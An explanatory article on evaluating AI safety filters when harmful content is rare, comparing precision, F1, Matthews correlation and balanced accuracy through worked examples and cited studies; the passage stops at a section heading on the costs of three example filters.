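# How to score safety filters when harmful content is rare: F1, Matthews correlation and what validation needs beyond them

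## What does a safety filter do, and how are its errors counted?

A safety filter is a classifier that labels text as harmful or harmless. The text may be a user's message to a language model, the model's reply, or a document that a developer might train a model on. Most filters give each item a score and flag those above a threshold the developer has chosen. In real use, harmful items are usually rare, often well under one in a hundred, and their rarity has a large effect on the numbers people use to judge a filter.

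### Live traffic and training data

An output filter runs while people use the model, and may check what goes in as well as what comes out. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one in which small AI systems check requests to the language model Claude Fable 5. When one of them detects a safeguarded biology task, the request goes to Opus 5, which has weaker biological capabilities. The filter can fail by sending someone who only wanted help with a lab result to the weaker model, or by letting someone working on a weapon through to the stronger one. Anthropic thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it narrowed the filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests.

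A training-data filter removes documents before a model is trained. *DETER* (2026), a paper on keeping chosen knowledge out of language models, describes one for medical text. A classifier scored every document in the training corpus, and the researchers removed the highest-scoring documents until these made up 20% of the corpus's tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). On test data, the filter removed 99% of medical documents, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. The researchers accepted removing so many non-medical documents because a model's prediction error on the target subject falls quickly when even a few documents on that subject get through. The threshold with the best F1, a common summary score defined below, would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus.

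So the same number of errors can matter differently for live traffic and training data. A false alarm on live traffic gives a person a worse answer, but the developer can retune the filter later, as Anthropic did. A false alarm on training data removes some useful text, and no user notices. If the filter misses a harmful document in the training data, the document has already shaped the model by the time anyone finds it, and retuning the filter only helps the next model.

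### The four possible results

Each item has a true label and a verdict from the filter, which gives four combinations. The table of these is called a confusion matrix.

| | Filter flags the item | Filter lets the item through |
|---|---|---|
| Item is harmful | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a miss |
| Item is harmless | False positive (FP), a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

"Positive" here means harmful, because the filter is there to catch harmful content. Some authors treat the safe class as positive instead, which changes some scores a great deal. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial built from constructed examples, scores the same predictions for 1,000 cases with each class as positive in turn. F1 is 0.727 when the rare class is positive and 0.984 when the common class is positive.

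Before anyone can fill in the table, they have to decide what counts as one item. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), another study of removing medical text from training data, shows how much this choice affects the error count. Only about 23% of documents in its corpus contained no medical tokens. A classifier that judged whole documents labelled 18% of the corpus's documents medical, but a finer analysis found that only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing one of these documents is a success when counting by document, but when counting by token, about half of what was removed was harmless.

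The counts also depend on where the line between harmful and harmless is drawn. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes an audit of a safety classifier that graded the severity of harm in training documents. Of 975 documents it had graded as severe, a second review confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical false alarms included spam, source code and safety data sheets. The share of correct flags was therefore about 3% if "positive" means severe, but about 39% if it means anything worse than benign. The audit could not measure how much harmful text the classifier missed, because the auditors sampled only documents it had already graded as harmful.

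Counting errors also requires true labels, which a person or another system must supply. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of its own conversations just after replying. These assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, with false alarms on 1% of the rest. Because the stronger classifier supplied the labels, a harmful conversation that both systems overlooked does not count as a miss.

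### The measures

All the basic measures come from the four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all items | Share of all items that are truly harmful |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of harmful items that the filter flags |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless items that the filter flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged items that are truly harmful |
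| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | Share of all items that the filter gets right |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2 | Average of the shares it gets right in each class |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, needs a longer formula:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{\text{harmful} \times \text{harmless} \times \text{flagged} \times \text{passed}}}$$

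The words under the square root stand for the row and column totals of the confusion matrix: TP + FN items are harmful, FP + TN are harmless, TP + FP are flagged, and FN + TN are let through.

Several of these measures have other names. Medical writers call recall "sensitivity", and "specificity" is one minus the false-positive rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) treats a guardrail as a classifier that either blocks or passes a query. It uses a missed-attack rate, which is one minus recall, and a benign pass rate, which is the same as specificity.

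Recall is calculated over harmful items only, and the false-positive rate over harmless items only, so adding more harmless items of the same kind to a test set changes neither. The denominator of precision includes both true positives, which are harmful, and false positives, which are harmless, so precision depends on how many items of each class the test set contains.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, give this as the reason for using F1 on imbalanced data, because a filter cannot get a good F1 from high recall alone. With recall at 0.90 and precision at 0.083, the ordinary average would be 0.49, but F1 is 0.151.

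MCC takes true negatives into account, while F1 does not. MCC is the Pearson correlation between the true labels and the filter's verdicts, both coded as ones and zeros. It ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means the verdicts carry no information about the labels. Baygin and colleagues showed the difference by holding true positives at 90, misses at 10 and false alarms at 10 while raising true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 stayed at 0.900, while MCC rose from −0.100 to 0.899.

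### One filter on two test sets

Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful messages (a recall of 0.90) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 0.01). Its developer tries it first on a balanced test of 10,000 items, half of them harmful, and then on 1,000,000 messages of real traffic, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Balanced test | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
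| Prevalence | 50% | 0.1% |
| True positives | 4,500 | 900 |
| False negatives | 500 | 100 |
| False positives | 50 | 9,990 |
| True negatives | 4,950 | 989,010 |
| Precision | 0.989 | 0.083 |
| F1 | 0.942 | 0.151 |
| MCC | 0.894 | 0.271 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.945 |

The filter is the same in both columns. Almost every flag is correct on the balanced test, but only 900 of the 10,890 flags on real traffic are correct, so a reviewer would check about twelve flagged messages for each harmful one they found.

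A prevalence of 0.1% is plausible. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained indicators of suicidal thinking and that 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These messages come from people in distress and call for care rather than blocking, but their rarity creates the same problem for a system that has to detect them. OpenAI compared it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

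### Getting precision from prevalence

Bayes' rule makes the connection exact. Write $\pi$ for prevalence, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate, and draw one item at random. The chance that it is harmful and the filter flags it is $r\pi$. The chance that it is harmless and the filter flags it anyway is $f(1-\pi)$. Precision is the harmful part of all the flags:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

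On real traffic, the numerator is 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0009. The false-positive term in the denominator is 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999, about eleven times as large, because the 1% false-positive rate applies to the 99.9% of traffic that is harmless. Precision is therefore 0.083.

The formula is easier to use in odds, meaning the ratio of harmful to harmless:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{r}{f} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

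A flag from this filter multiplies the odds of harm by 0.90/0.01 = 90, however common harmful content is. If the odds start even, a flag raises them to 90 to 1. If they start at 1 to 999, a flag raises them to 90 to 999, or roughly 1 to 11. Precision is one half when the starting odds are 1 to 90, which is a prevalence of about 1.1%. At lower prevalence, most flags are false alarms.

Precision falls faster as harmful content gets rarer. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (Balayla, 2021) shows that the curve of precision against prevalence bends most sharply at $\sqrt{f}/(\sqrt{r}+\sqrt{f})$. For this filter, that is a prevalence of about 9.5%, where precision is still 0.90. Above the bend, each percentage-point drop in prevalence lowers precision by less than a point. Below it, each drop lowers precision by more than a point, and by more each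 time. Most safety filters operate far below the bend, so a developer who goes from a half-harmful test set to a tenth-harmful one, and sees precision slip only from 0.99 to 0.91, may well wrongly conclude that class mix matters little.

### What happens to F1 and MCC

Since F1 contains precision, it has to move as well, and Balayla also writes it as a function of prevalence. The dependence is easier to follow with one more symbol. Let $q = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$ be the share of all items that the filter flags. Dividing the four counts by the number of items then gives:

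$$F_1 = \frac{2r\pi}{q + \pi} \qquad\qquad \text{MCC} = (r-f)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

As harmful items get rarer, $\pi$ goes on shrinking but $q$ does not. It levels off near 0.01, because the harmless items alone produce that many flags. F1 therefore ends up falling in proportion to prevalence, and MCC in proportion to its square root. The running filter gives these values:

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | MCC | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
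|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.894 | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.894 | 0.981 | 0.900 |
| 1% | 0.476 | 0.623 | 0.650 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| 0.1% | 0.083 | 0.151 | 0.271 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 0.01% | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.089 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |

MCC can vary with prevalence, even though it has a reputation as the right measure for imbalanced data and Liu and colleagues describe it as particularly informative there. In the table, MCC stays about the same between a prevalence of 50% and 10%, but it loses most of its value between 1% and 0.01%, although the filter makes its two kinds of error at the same rates throughout. MCC and F1 are also on different scales, so the MCC of 0.271 at a prevalence of 0.1% does not describe a better filter than the F1 of 0.151 beside it.

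Baygin and colleagues ran the same exercise with a weaker classifier, at a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. As prevalence fell from 0.5 to 0.001, F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.016 and MCC from 0.704 to 0.074, while balanced accuracy stayed at 0.850. They also examined 22 common measures and found that prevalence alone changes eleven of them.

### Why accuracy fails

The last column of the table shows a filter that never flags anything. Out of the million messages, it is right about all 999,000 harmless ones and wrong about all 1,000 harmful ones, so its accuracy is 99.9%. The filter that catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages has an accuracy of 99.0%, so judging by accuracy alone would favor having no filter.

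A filter has lower accuracy than one that never flags anything whenever its false alarms outnumber its catches, which means its precision is below one half. The working filter gets TP + TN items right, while the one that never flags gets all FP + TN harmless items right, so the difference is TP − FP. For the filter in the running example, this difference is negative at any prevalence below about 1.1%. Most filters for rare harms, including good ones, will be less accurate than a filter that never flags.

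The effect appears in real evaluations. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) includes an error analysis of an automated grader that judged 5,000 language-model responses, of which human annotators had labelled 146 harmful. The grader correctly flagged 70 of the harmful responses, missed the other 76 and raised 233 false alarms, giving a precision of 0.231 and a recall of 0.479. Its accuracy at separating harmful from harmless responses works out to 93.8%, below the 97.1% it would have scored by calling all 5,000 harmless. Its F1 was only 0.312 and its MCC only 0.304.

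Balanced accuracy does not have this problem. A filter that never flags gets 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and the example filter gets 0.945 at any prevalence. MCC is undefined for a filter that never flags, because its denominator is zero. But balanced accuracy gives each class half the weight, however small the class. On the million messages, it therefore treats one percentage point of recall, which is 10 harmful messages, as equal to one percentage point of false-positive rate, which is 9,990 harmless ones. It is also 0.945 whether 1 in 100 flags is wrong or 11 in 12 are, so it is of little use for estimating how many false alarms users or reviewers will face.

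### Comparing scores from different test sets

F1 and MCC both change with prevalence, so a reader cannot use either to compare filters across test sets with different proportions of harmful content. An F1 of 0.94 in one paper and 0.15 in another may describe the same filter. The same problem can arise within a single study. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, human annotators labelled 17.1% of prompts harmful but only 2.9% of responses, so a lower F1 on responses would not by itself mean that responses are harder to judge. If the response grader kept the same error rates on a test set where half the responses were harmful, its precision would rise from 0.231 to about 0.91, and its F1 from 0.312 to about 0.63.

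A reader needs a filter's recall, its false-positive rate and a prevalence to work out how it would score on a different class mix. Published figures often lack one of the three. Zhang and colleagues' recall of 78% and false-positive rate of 1%, taken at face value, imply a precision of 0.44 if one conversation in a hundred is harmful and less than 0.01 if one in ten thousand is. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is the share flagged, $q$. False alarms are a subset of flags, so the false-positive rate per session is at most about 5% if harmful sessions are rare, but precision and recall could be almost anything.

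All of these conversions assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the class mix changes. That holds if only the number of items in each class differs, but it often fails in practice because people who build a test set with plenty of harmful items also tend to choose which items go in. OpenAI chose conversations for its offline tests that were likely to draw bad responses from its models, and warned that the error rates on them do not represent average traffic. Harmless items can also be unusual. A test full of innocent questions about poisons will produce more false alarms per hundred items than a day of ordinary messages, so the 1% false-positive rate in the formula is wrong whatever the prevalence.

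## Does Matthews correlation rank filters differently from F1 when harmful items are scarce?

A developer choosing between two filters can run both on the same messages, so prevalence is the same for both and only the order of their scores matters. Researchers often choose MCC over F1 for this comparison because their classes are imbalanced, but the best-known argument for doing so mainly concerns data where most items are positive. When positives are scarce, MCC is very close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, and it usually ranks filters in the same order as F1.

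### The example behind the case for MCC

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommended that all scientific communities use MCC rather than F1 or accuracy to score two-class problems. Their leading example, A1, has 100 patients, of whom 91 are sick and 9 are healthy. The classifier correctly calls 90 of the sick patients sick and misses one. It also calls all 9 healthy patients sick. Sick is the positive class, so TP = 90, FN = 1, FP = 9 and TN = 0, which gives:

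$$F_1 = \frac{180}{180+9+1} = 0.95 \qquad\qquad \text{MCC} = \frac{90 \times 0 - 9 \times 1}{\sqrt{91 \times 9 \times 99 \times 1}} = -0.03$$

Someone who saw only the F1 score would think this classifier was excellent, although it recognized no healthy patients. Its MCC is close to what guessing would produce.

If healthy becomes the positive class, positives are scarce. With the same predictions, the classifier finds none of the 9 positives, raises one false alarm and has 90 true negatives. F1 drops to 0, but MCC is still −0.03 because swapping the classes does not change its formula. The misleading F1 in A1 therefore depends on positives being common. Chicco and Jurman's two examples with scarce positives support this, and their own table lists F1 as informative in both. One classifier wrongly flags 89 of 90 healthy patients and has an F1 of 0.17 and an MCC of −0.19. The other finds only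 2 of 11 sick patients and has an F1 of 0.29 and an MCC of 0.31.

The high F1 in A1 comes almost entirely from prevalence. A filter that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence $\pi$, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$:

| Prevalence | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.947 |
| 50% | 0.667 |
| 10% | 0.182 |
| 1% | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 |

Among filters that ignore the content of messages, one that flags everything has the highest expected F1. A filter that flags a random share $s$ of messages has precision equal to the prevalence $\pi$ and recall $s$, so its F1 is about $2\pi s/(\pi+s)$, which is highest when $s$ is 1. In A1, where prevalence is 91%, calling every patient sick would give an F1 of 0.953, slightly above the classifier's 0.947. The formula for MCC gives zero divided by zero when a filter flags everything. Chicco and Jurman replace the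 empty cells of the confusion matrix with a tiny number and show that MCC approaches zero as that number shrinks.

They also found the problem in real data from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. A support vector machine, one of five kinds of classifier they trained, had an average F1 of 0.75 and an MCC of 0.29, and correctly identified only 40% of the healthy people. At that prevalence, labeling everyone as having cancer would give an F1 of about 0.78. The best classifier also depended on the score. A nearest-neighbor classifier had the highest F1 (0.87, against 0.81 for gradient boosting), while gradient boosting had the highest MCC (0.55, against 0.48) and recognized more of the healthy people.

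Test sets for safety filters can look like this too. Suppose a developer collects 900 attack prompts and adds 100 harmless requests for contrast. A filter that blocks everything has an F1 of 0.947 on this set and an MCC of zero by Chicco and Jurman's convention, so MCC is the safer score here. The false-positive rate of 100% would show the problem just as well. On traffic where one message in a thousand is harmful, the same filter has an F1 of 0.002, which is low enough to show that the filter is poor.

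### What happens to MCC as harmless items pile up

F1 leaves out true negatives and MCC includes them, which is the usual reason for preferring MCC. But true negatives make less and less difference to MCC as they become more numerous. Crall (2026), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves this in a few steps. Take the MCC formula and divide the top and the bottom by TN. Dividing a square root by TN means dividing what is under it by TN squared, so the two totals that contain TN (harmless items and passed items) take one TN each:

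$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP - \dfrac{FP \times FN}{TN}}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)\left(1+\dfrac{FP}{TN}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{FN}{TN}\right)}}$$

Keep TP, FP and FN fixed and let TN grow. Every fraction with TN underneath shrinks to zero, which leaves:

$$\frac{TP}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)}} = \sqrt{\frac{TP}{TP+FP} \times \frac{TP}{TP+FN}} = \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

This is the geometric mean of precision and recall, also called the Fowlkes–Mallows index. The proof assumes only that the test set contains at least one harmful item and that the filter flags at least one item. Crall also gives a version verified with the proof checker Lean.

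Ecologists knew the result decades earlier under other names. They count the sites where two species both occur, where only one occurs and where neither does. MCC is their phi coefficient, and the geometric mean of precision and recall is their Ochiai index. Janson and Vegelius noted the limit in 1981, as Crall found when revising the paper. They wanted to measure how often two meadow flowers grow together without the result changing when someone added swamps and city streets to the survey. Adding a million recipe requests that no filter would flag to a safety test is like adding those swamps and streets.

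The filter from the previous section, with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, shows how soon the two scores converge:

| Prevalence | F1 | Geometric mean | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.942 | 0.943 | 0.894 |
| 10% | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.894 |
| 1% | 0.623 | 0.655 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 0.151 | 0.273 | 0.271 |
| 0.01% | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, MCC is 0.271 and the geometric mean is 0.273. The theorem keeps the number of false alarms fixed while true negatives grow, but on real traffic more harmless messages also mean more false alarms. If recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ are fixed instead, the ratio of MCC to the geometric mean approaches $(1-f/r)/\sqrt{1-f}$ as harmful items get rarer. This limit is 0.994 for this filter, so a gap of about half a percent remains however rare harm becomes. For a filter with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive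 rate of 0.10, the limit is 0.92. If a filter flags at random, $f$ equals $r$ and MCC is zero, but the geometric mean is still positive. MCC therefore partly corrects for chance, but the correction is tiny for any filter accurate enough to use on live traffic.

### Three filters in a different order

The practical difference between F1 and MCC on rare harms is therefore close to the difference between two ways of averaging precision and recall. Writing $p$ for precision, the harmonic and geometric means are related by:

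$$F_1 = \sqrt{p\,r} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{p/r}+\sqrt{r/p}}$$

The second factor is 1 when precision and recall are equal, 0.94 when one is twice the other, 0.80 at four times and 0.57 at ten times. F1 is therefore the geometric mean of precision and recall, reduced when the two are unequal, and a large enough reduction can change which filter ranks first.

Take 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and three filters:

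| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 500 | 980 | 270 |
| Harmful messages missed | 500 | 20 | 730 |
| False alarms | 500 | 2,650 | 6 |
| Precision | 0.500 | 0.270 | 0.978 |
| Recall | 0.500 | 0.980 | 0.270 |
| F1 | 0.500 | 0.423 | 0.423 |
| MCC | 0.4995 | 0.514 | 0.514 |

Filter A has the highest F1 and the lowest MCC. Its precision and recall are equal, so its F1 equals their geometric mean, while B and C each have an F1 about 18% below theirs.

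The tie between B and C seems more worrying. B catches nearly every harmful message but raises 2,650 false alarms, while C raises only six but misses 730 harmful messages. Almost everyone would prefer one to the other, depending on how much harm each kind of error does. Yet B and C have the same F1 and the same MCC to three decimal places, because each filter's precision almost equals the other's recall, and swapping the two values doesn't change either kind of average.

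MCC would separate B and C if the test set had fewer harmless messages. With 9,000 harmless messages instead of 999,000, and every count in the table except the true negatives unchanged, F1 would stay the same, but MCC would be 0.444 for A, 0.428 for B and 0.493 for C. B, which was level with C on the large sample, would now be clearly behind it and in last place. The true negatives carry information about B and C, but the large sample has so many of them that this information does not affect the score.

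### How far the two scores can disagree

Lavazza and Morasca (2022), in *Comparing φ and the F-measure as performance metrics for software-related classifications*, worked out which values of MCC are possible for a given F1 and prevalence. Their formulas give these ranges for a classifier with an F1 of 0.4:

| Prevalence | Lowest possible MCC | Highest possible MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.577 | 0.378 |
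| 5% | 0.367 | 0.490 |
| 0.1% | 0.399 | 0.500 |

On a balanced test set, an F1 of 0.4 is compatible with anything from a fairly good classifier to one that is wrong more often than right. At 5% prevalence, the range is much narrower. Lavazza and Morasca conclude that the two scores tend to rank classifiers alike when positives are rare. They are right about the tendency, but the range hardly narrows further between 5% and 0.1%. Even as prevalence approaches zero, MCC can lie anywhere from $F_1$ itself, when precision and recall are equal, up to $\sqrt{F_1/(2-F_1)}$, when one of them is 1.

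Filters A, B and C fit inside these limits. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a filter with an F1 of 0.423 can have an MCC as high as 0.518, while one with an F1 of 0.500 can have an MCC as low as 0.4995. The filter with the lower F1 can therefore have the higher MCC.

The same formulas show when MCC cannot reverse an F1 ranking. If one filter has an F1 of 0.90 on rare harms, any other with an F1 above 0.905 is certain to have a higher MCC. If the first has an F1 of 0.30, the second needs about 0.42. The required lead is never more than about 0.14, so MCC ranks two filters in the same order as F1 whenever their F1 scores on the same traffic differ by more than that. A smaller lead may or may not hold under MCC, depending on how far apart each filter's precision and recall are.

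Lavazza and Morasca generally favor MCC and advise using the F-measure only when positives are very rare, though other researchers cite that same imbalance as a reason to avoid it. They also point out that the complaint that F1 ignores true negatives is weaker when everyone uses the same test set. The number of harmless items is then fixed, so true negatives equal that number minus the false alarms, which F1 already includes.

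### Choosing a threshold with either score

All of these comparisons, which use A1 and filters A, B and C, treat the tables of counts as fixed. But a developer who adopts a score usually also tunes the filter to maximize it, so the choice of score affects the confusion matrix. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, argue that it is therefore a mistake to compare scores only on fixed tables.

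The researchers simulated 100,000 items from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, one for each class, and trained a logistic regression classifier to separate them. They then chose the threshold with the best MCC and repeated this with ever fewer positives. Although the two distributions stayed the same, recall at the best threshold fell from 77% when positives were 30% of the data to 32% when they were 1%. They did not test F1 itself, but they tested one F-score that gives recall more weight and one that gives precision more weight. At a prevalence of 1%, thresholds chosen by these scores caught 43% and 18% of positives, respectively. All three thresholds missed most positives at this prevalence, so a developer who tunes a filter to MCC or an F-score on realistic traffic may end up with one that misses most harmful content.

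Holzmann and Klar see this as a fault and propose modified scores that keep recall up. At a prevalence of 1%, the threshold selected using one modified MCC caught 70% of positives but also flagged about 7% of negatives. That gives a precision of roughly 9%, compared with about 35% at the threshold selected using ordinary MCC. It is hard to call either threshold wrong without knowing what the filter is for. A precision of 9% may be fine if flagged messages go to a second, more careful check, but probably not if a flag blocks the user.

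### How often published comparisons reverse

Yao and Shepperd (2020), in *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance*, counted how often F1 and MCC favor different classifiers in published research on software defect prediction, where a classifier predicts which parts of a program contain bugs. They looked for refereed papers published since 2014 that reported both scores for the same comparisons on unseen data, and 8 of their 53 search results qualified. These papers contained 4,017 pairs of classifiers run on the same data set, and the two scores favored different classifiers in 927 of them, or 23%. *The impact of using biased performance metrics on software defect prediction research* (Yao and Shepperd, 2021), a larger follow-up, covered 38 studies and 12,471 pairs, and the scores disagreed in 21.95% of them.

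Yao and Shepperd treat each reversal as an error caused by F1. This assumes that MCC gives the correct order, which can't be established by counting disagreements. Many of the reversals were also between classifiers with similar scores, since the median difference in F1 was only 0.066 in the first study. Among the third of pairs with the smallest F1 differences, 34% reversed, compared with 14% among the third with the largest.

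Across the 112 data sets in the first study, they found more reversals in data sets closer to half positive, though the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.24). They had expected imbalance to make reversals more common, but Lavazza and Morasca's ranges would predict this result, since a given F1 allows a wider range of MCC values when positives are common. Half of the data sets had more than about 13.5% positives, and the lowest prevalence was 0.4%. Harm is rarer still in live traffic, so comparisons of filters there would probably reverse less than 23% of the time. The exact share would depend on how lopsided the filters were, which data on software defects can't show.

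The most extreme disagreements came from data on Log4j, a logging program, where more than 95% of the components were defective. Some classifiers had an almost perfect F1 but an MCC around zero or below. These published results show the same pattern as example A1. Yao and Shepperd suspected that the original researchers might have swapped the positive and negative classes.

### Can a mistake raise the score?

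In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) checked each score for five properties, allowing for any number of classes. In the table below, macro recall is the average of the recall for each class, which is the same as balanced accuracy when there are two classes. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for each class.

| Property | Accuracy | Macro recall | Macro F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
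| A further error never raises the score, and a further correct answer never lowers it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The score can depend on which class an answer concerns | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The score is an average over classes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changing prevalence alone leaves the score unchanged | No | Yes | No | No |
| Guessing has a known maximum score | No | Yes | Yes | Yes (always 0) |

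Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. It is easy to confuse with the F1 of the harmful class alone, which the rest of this discussion calls F1. The difference is large when harm is rare, because almost any filter has an F1 near 1 on the harmless class. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the filter in the running example has an F1 of 0.151 and a macro F1 of 0.573. A filter that never flags anything has a macro F1 of about 0.50.

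The first row of the table looks bad for MCC because additional errors raise it from 0 to 0.07 in Opitz's example. To see how this can happen, suppose a classifier sorts 100 documents into three categories, X, Y and Z. Of these, 90 belong in X, 5 in Y and 5 in Z, but the classifier puts them all in X, so its MCC is zero by the usual convention. Now add one more document from Z, which the classifier wrongly puts in Y. MCC rises to 0.13 because the classifier at least separated the document from the large group in X.

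With only two classes there is no third category to confuse things with, and the problem disappears. To check, write $N$ for the top of the MCC formula and $D$ for the bottom, and see how MCC changes when a false alarm is added:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{MCC}}{\partial FP} = \frac{1}{D}\left[-FN - \frac{N}{2}\left(\frac{1}{TP+FP}+\frac{1}{TN+FP}\right)\right]$$

If the filter is better than chance, $N$ is positive, so neither term in the square brackets can be above zero. If it is worse than chance, $N$ is negative and the second term becomes positive. But $N$ can be no lower than $-FP \times FN$, so that term is at most

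$$\frac{FN}{2}\left(\frac{FP}{TP+FP}+\frac{FP}{TN+FP}\right),$$

and each fraction in the brackets is at most 1. The second term can therefore cancel $-FN$ but never exceed it, and an extra false alarm never raises MCC. Swapping FP and FN gives the same result for an extra miss. In Opitz's general derivation, the term that can turn positive with three or more classes becomes $-2FN$ or $-2FP$ with two. His objection matters for a classifier that assigns one of several harm categories or severity grades, but not for a filter that only decides between harmful and harmless.

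Opitz also read 42 papers describing five years of classification competitions at SemEval, an annual language-processing event, to see how people choose scores in practice. Only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula for their score. About one in nine gave a sensible argument for choosing it, 14.3% gave a weak one, and the remaining 73.8% gave none or said something like "as is standard". One typical weak reason he quotes is that the data are imbalanced, which researchers have used to justify both macro F1 and MCC. Two different formulas go by the name macro F1, and their results can differ by as much as 0.5. One team in a 2023 competition learned too late that it had been tuning its system to the wrong formula.

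His own advice is to state the formula, argue for the choice and report more than one number. When there are only a few classes, he recommends giving recall for each, because someone who has an estimate of prevalence elsewhere can use those recalls to predict precision there. For a filter, recall on the two classes is equivalent to recall and the false-positive rate, so this is the same calculation as in the previous section.

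### The reply from MCC's defenders

The case for MCC does not depend only on A1. Chicco and Jurman's broader claim is that MCC is high only when a classifier gets most positives and most negatives right, whatever the class mix. An identity makes this exact. It uses specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate, and negative predictive value (NPV), the share of passed items that really are harmless:

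$$\text{MCC}^2 = (\text{recall}+\text{specificity}-1)\times(\text{precision}+\text{NPV}-1)$$

Neither bracket can be larger than 1. If MCC is 0.9, their product is 0.81, so each bracket must be at least 0.81, and so must each of the four rates. A high F1 doesn't guarantee high specificity or NPV. In A1, F1 is 0.95 and both are zero.

When harms are rare, though, specificity and NPV are close to 1 for nearly any filter that flags only a small part of the traffic. Filter A misses half of harmful messages, yet both rates are 0.9995. The useful part of the assurance is that precision and recall are each at least 0.81, but an F1 of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.818 for each.

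Yao and Shepperd give another argument for MCC, which is that a score of zero always means the classifier does no better than guessing. They compare a classifier that has 5 items in each of the four cells of the confusion matrix with one that has 85 true negatives and 5 items in each of the other cells. Both have an F1 of 0.5, but MCC is 0 for the first and 0.44 for the second. This is an advantage when prevalence is high or unknown. When prevalence is known to be 0.1%, guessing gives an expected F1 of at most 0.002, so an F1 of 0.15 is clearly far better than guessing.

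Defenders of MCC now recommend it as the default provided that positives and negatives matter equally and that classifying existing cases correctly matters as much as making reliable predictions. They accept that F1 can be more suitable when positives matter more. To compare classifiers across data sets with different prevalence, they prefer recall plus specificity minus one, which is balanced accuracy on another scale.

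Many safety filters do not meet the first condition. For example, Anthropic accepted many false alarms from its Fable 5 biology filter at launch to avoid a few catastrophic misses. Even defenders of MCC would not make it the default score there.

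## Which errors do F1 and Matthews correlation treat as worse?

A missed request for help with a weapon may be far worse than a harmless request wrongly blocked. To make "far worse" exact, let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost $k$, so that $k$ is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. The total cost of a filter's errors is then:

$$\text{cost} = k \times FN + FP$$

This formula assigns no cost to correct decisions. If a correct decision does have a cost, such as a reviewer's time on a correct flag, *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) subtracts it from the cost of the corresponding error, and the formula keeps its form.

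The value of $k$ also determines which items to flag. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost. Suppose an item has probability $\eta$ of being harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of $1-\eta$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $k\eta$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$\eta > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

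The threshold is 50% when $k$ is 1, 10% when $k$ is 9 and 1% when $k$ is 99. This rule needs calibrated probabilities. For example, about one in ten items scored 0.10 should be harmful. Resampling the training data can destroy this calibration.

### What filters A, B and C cost

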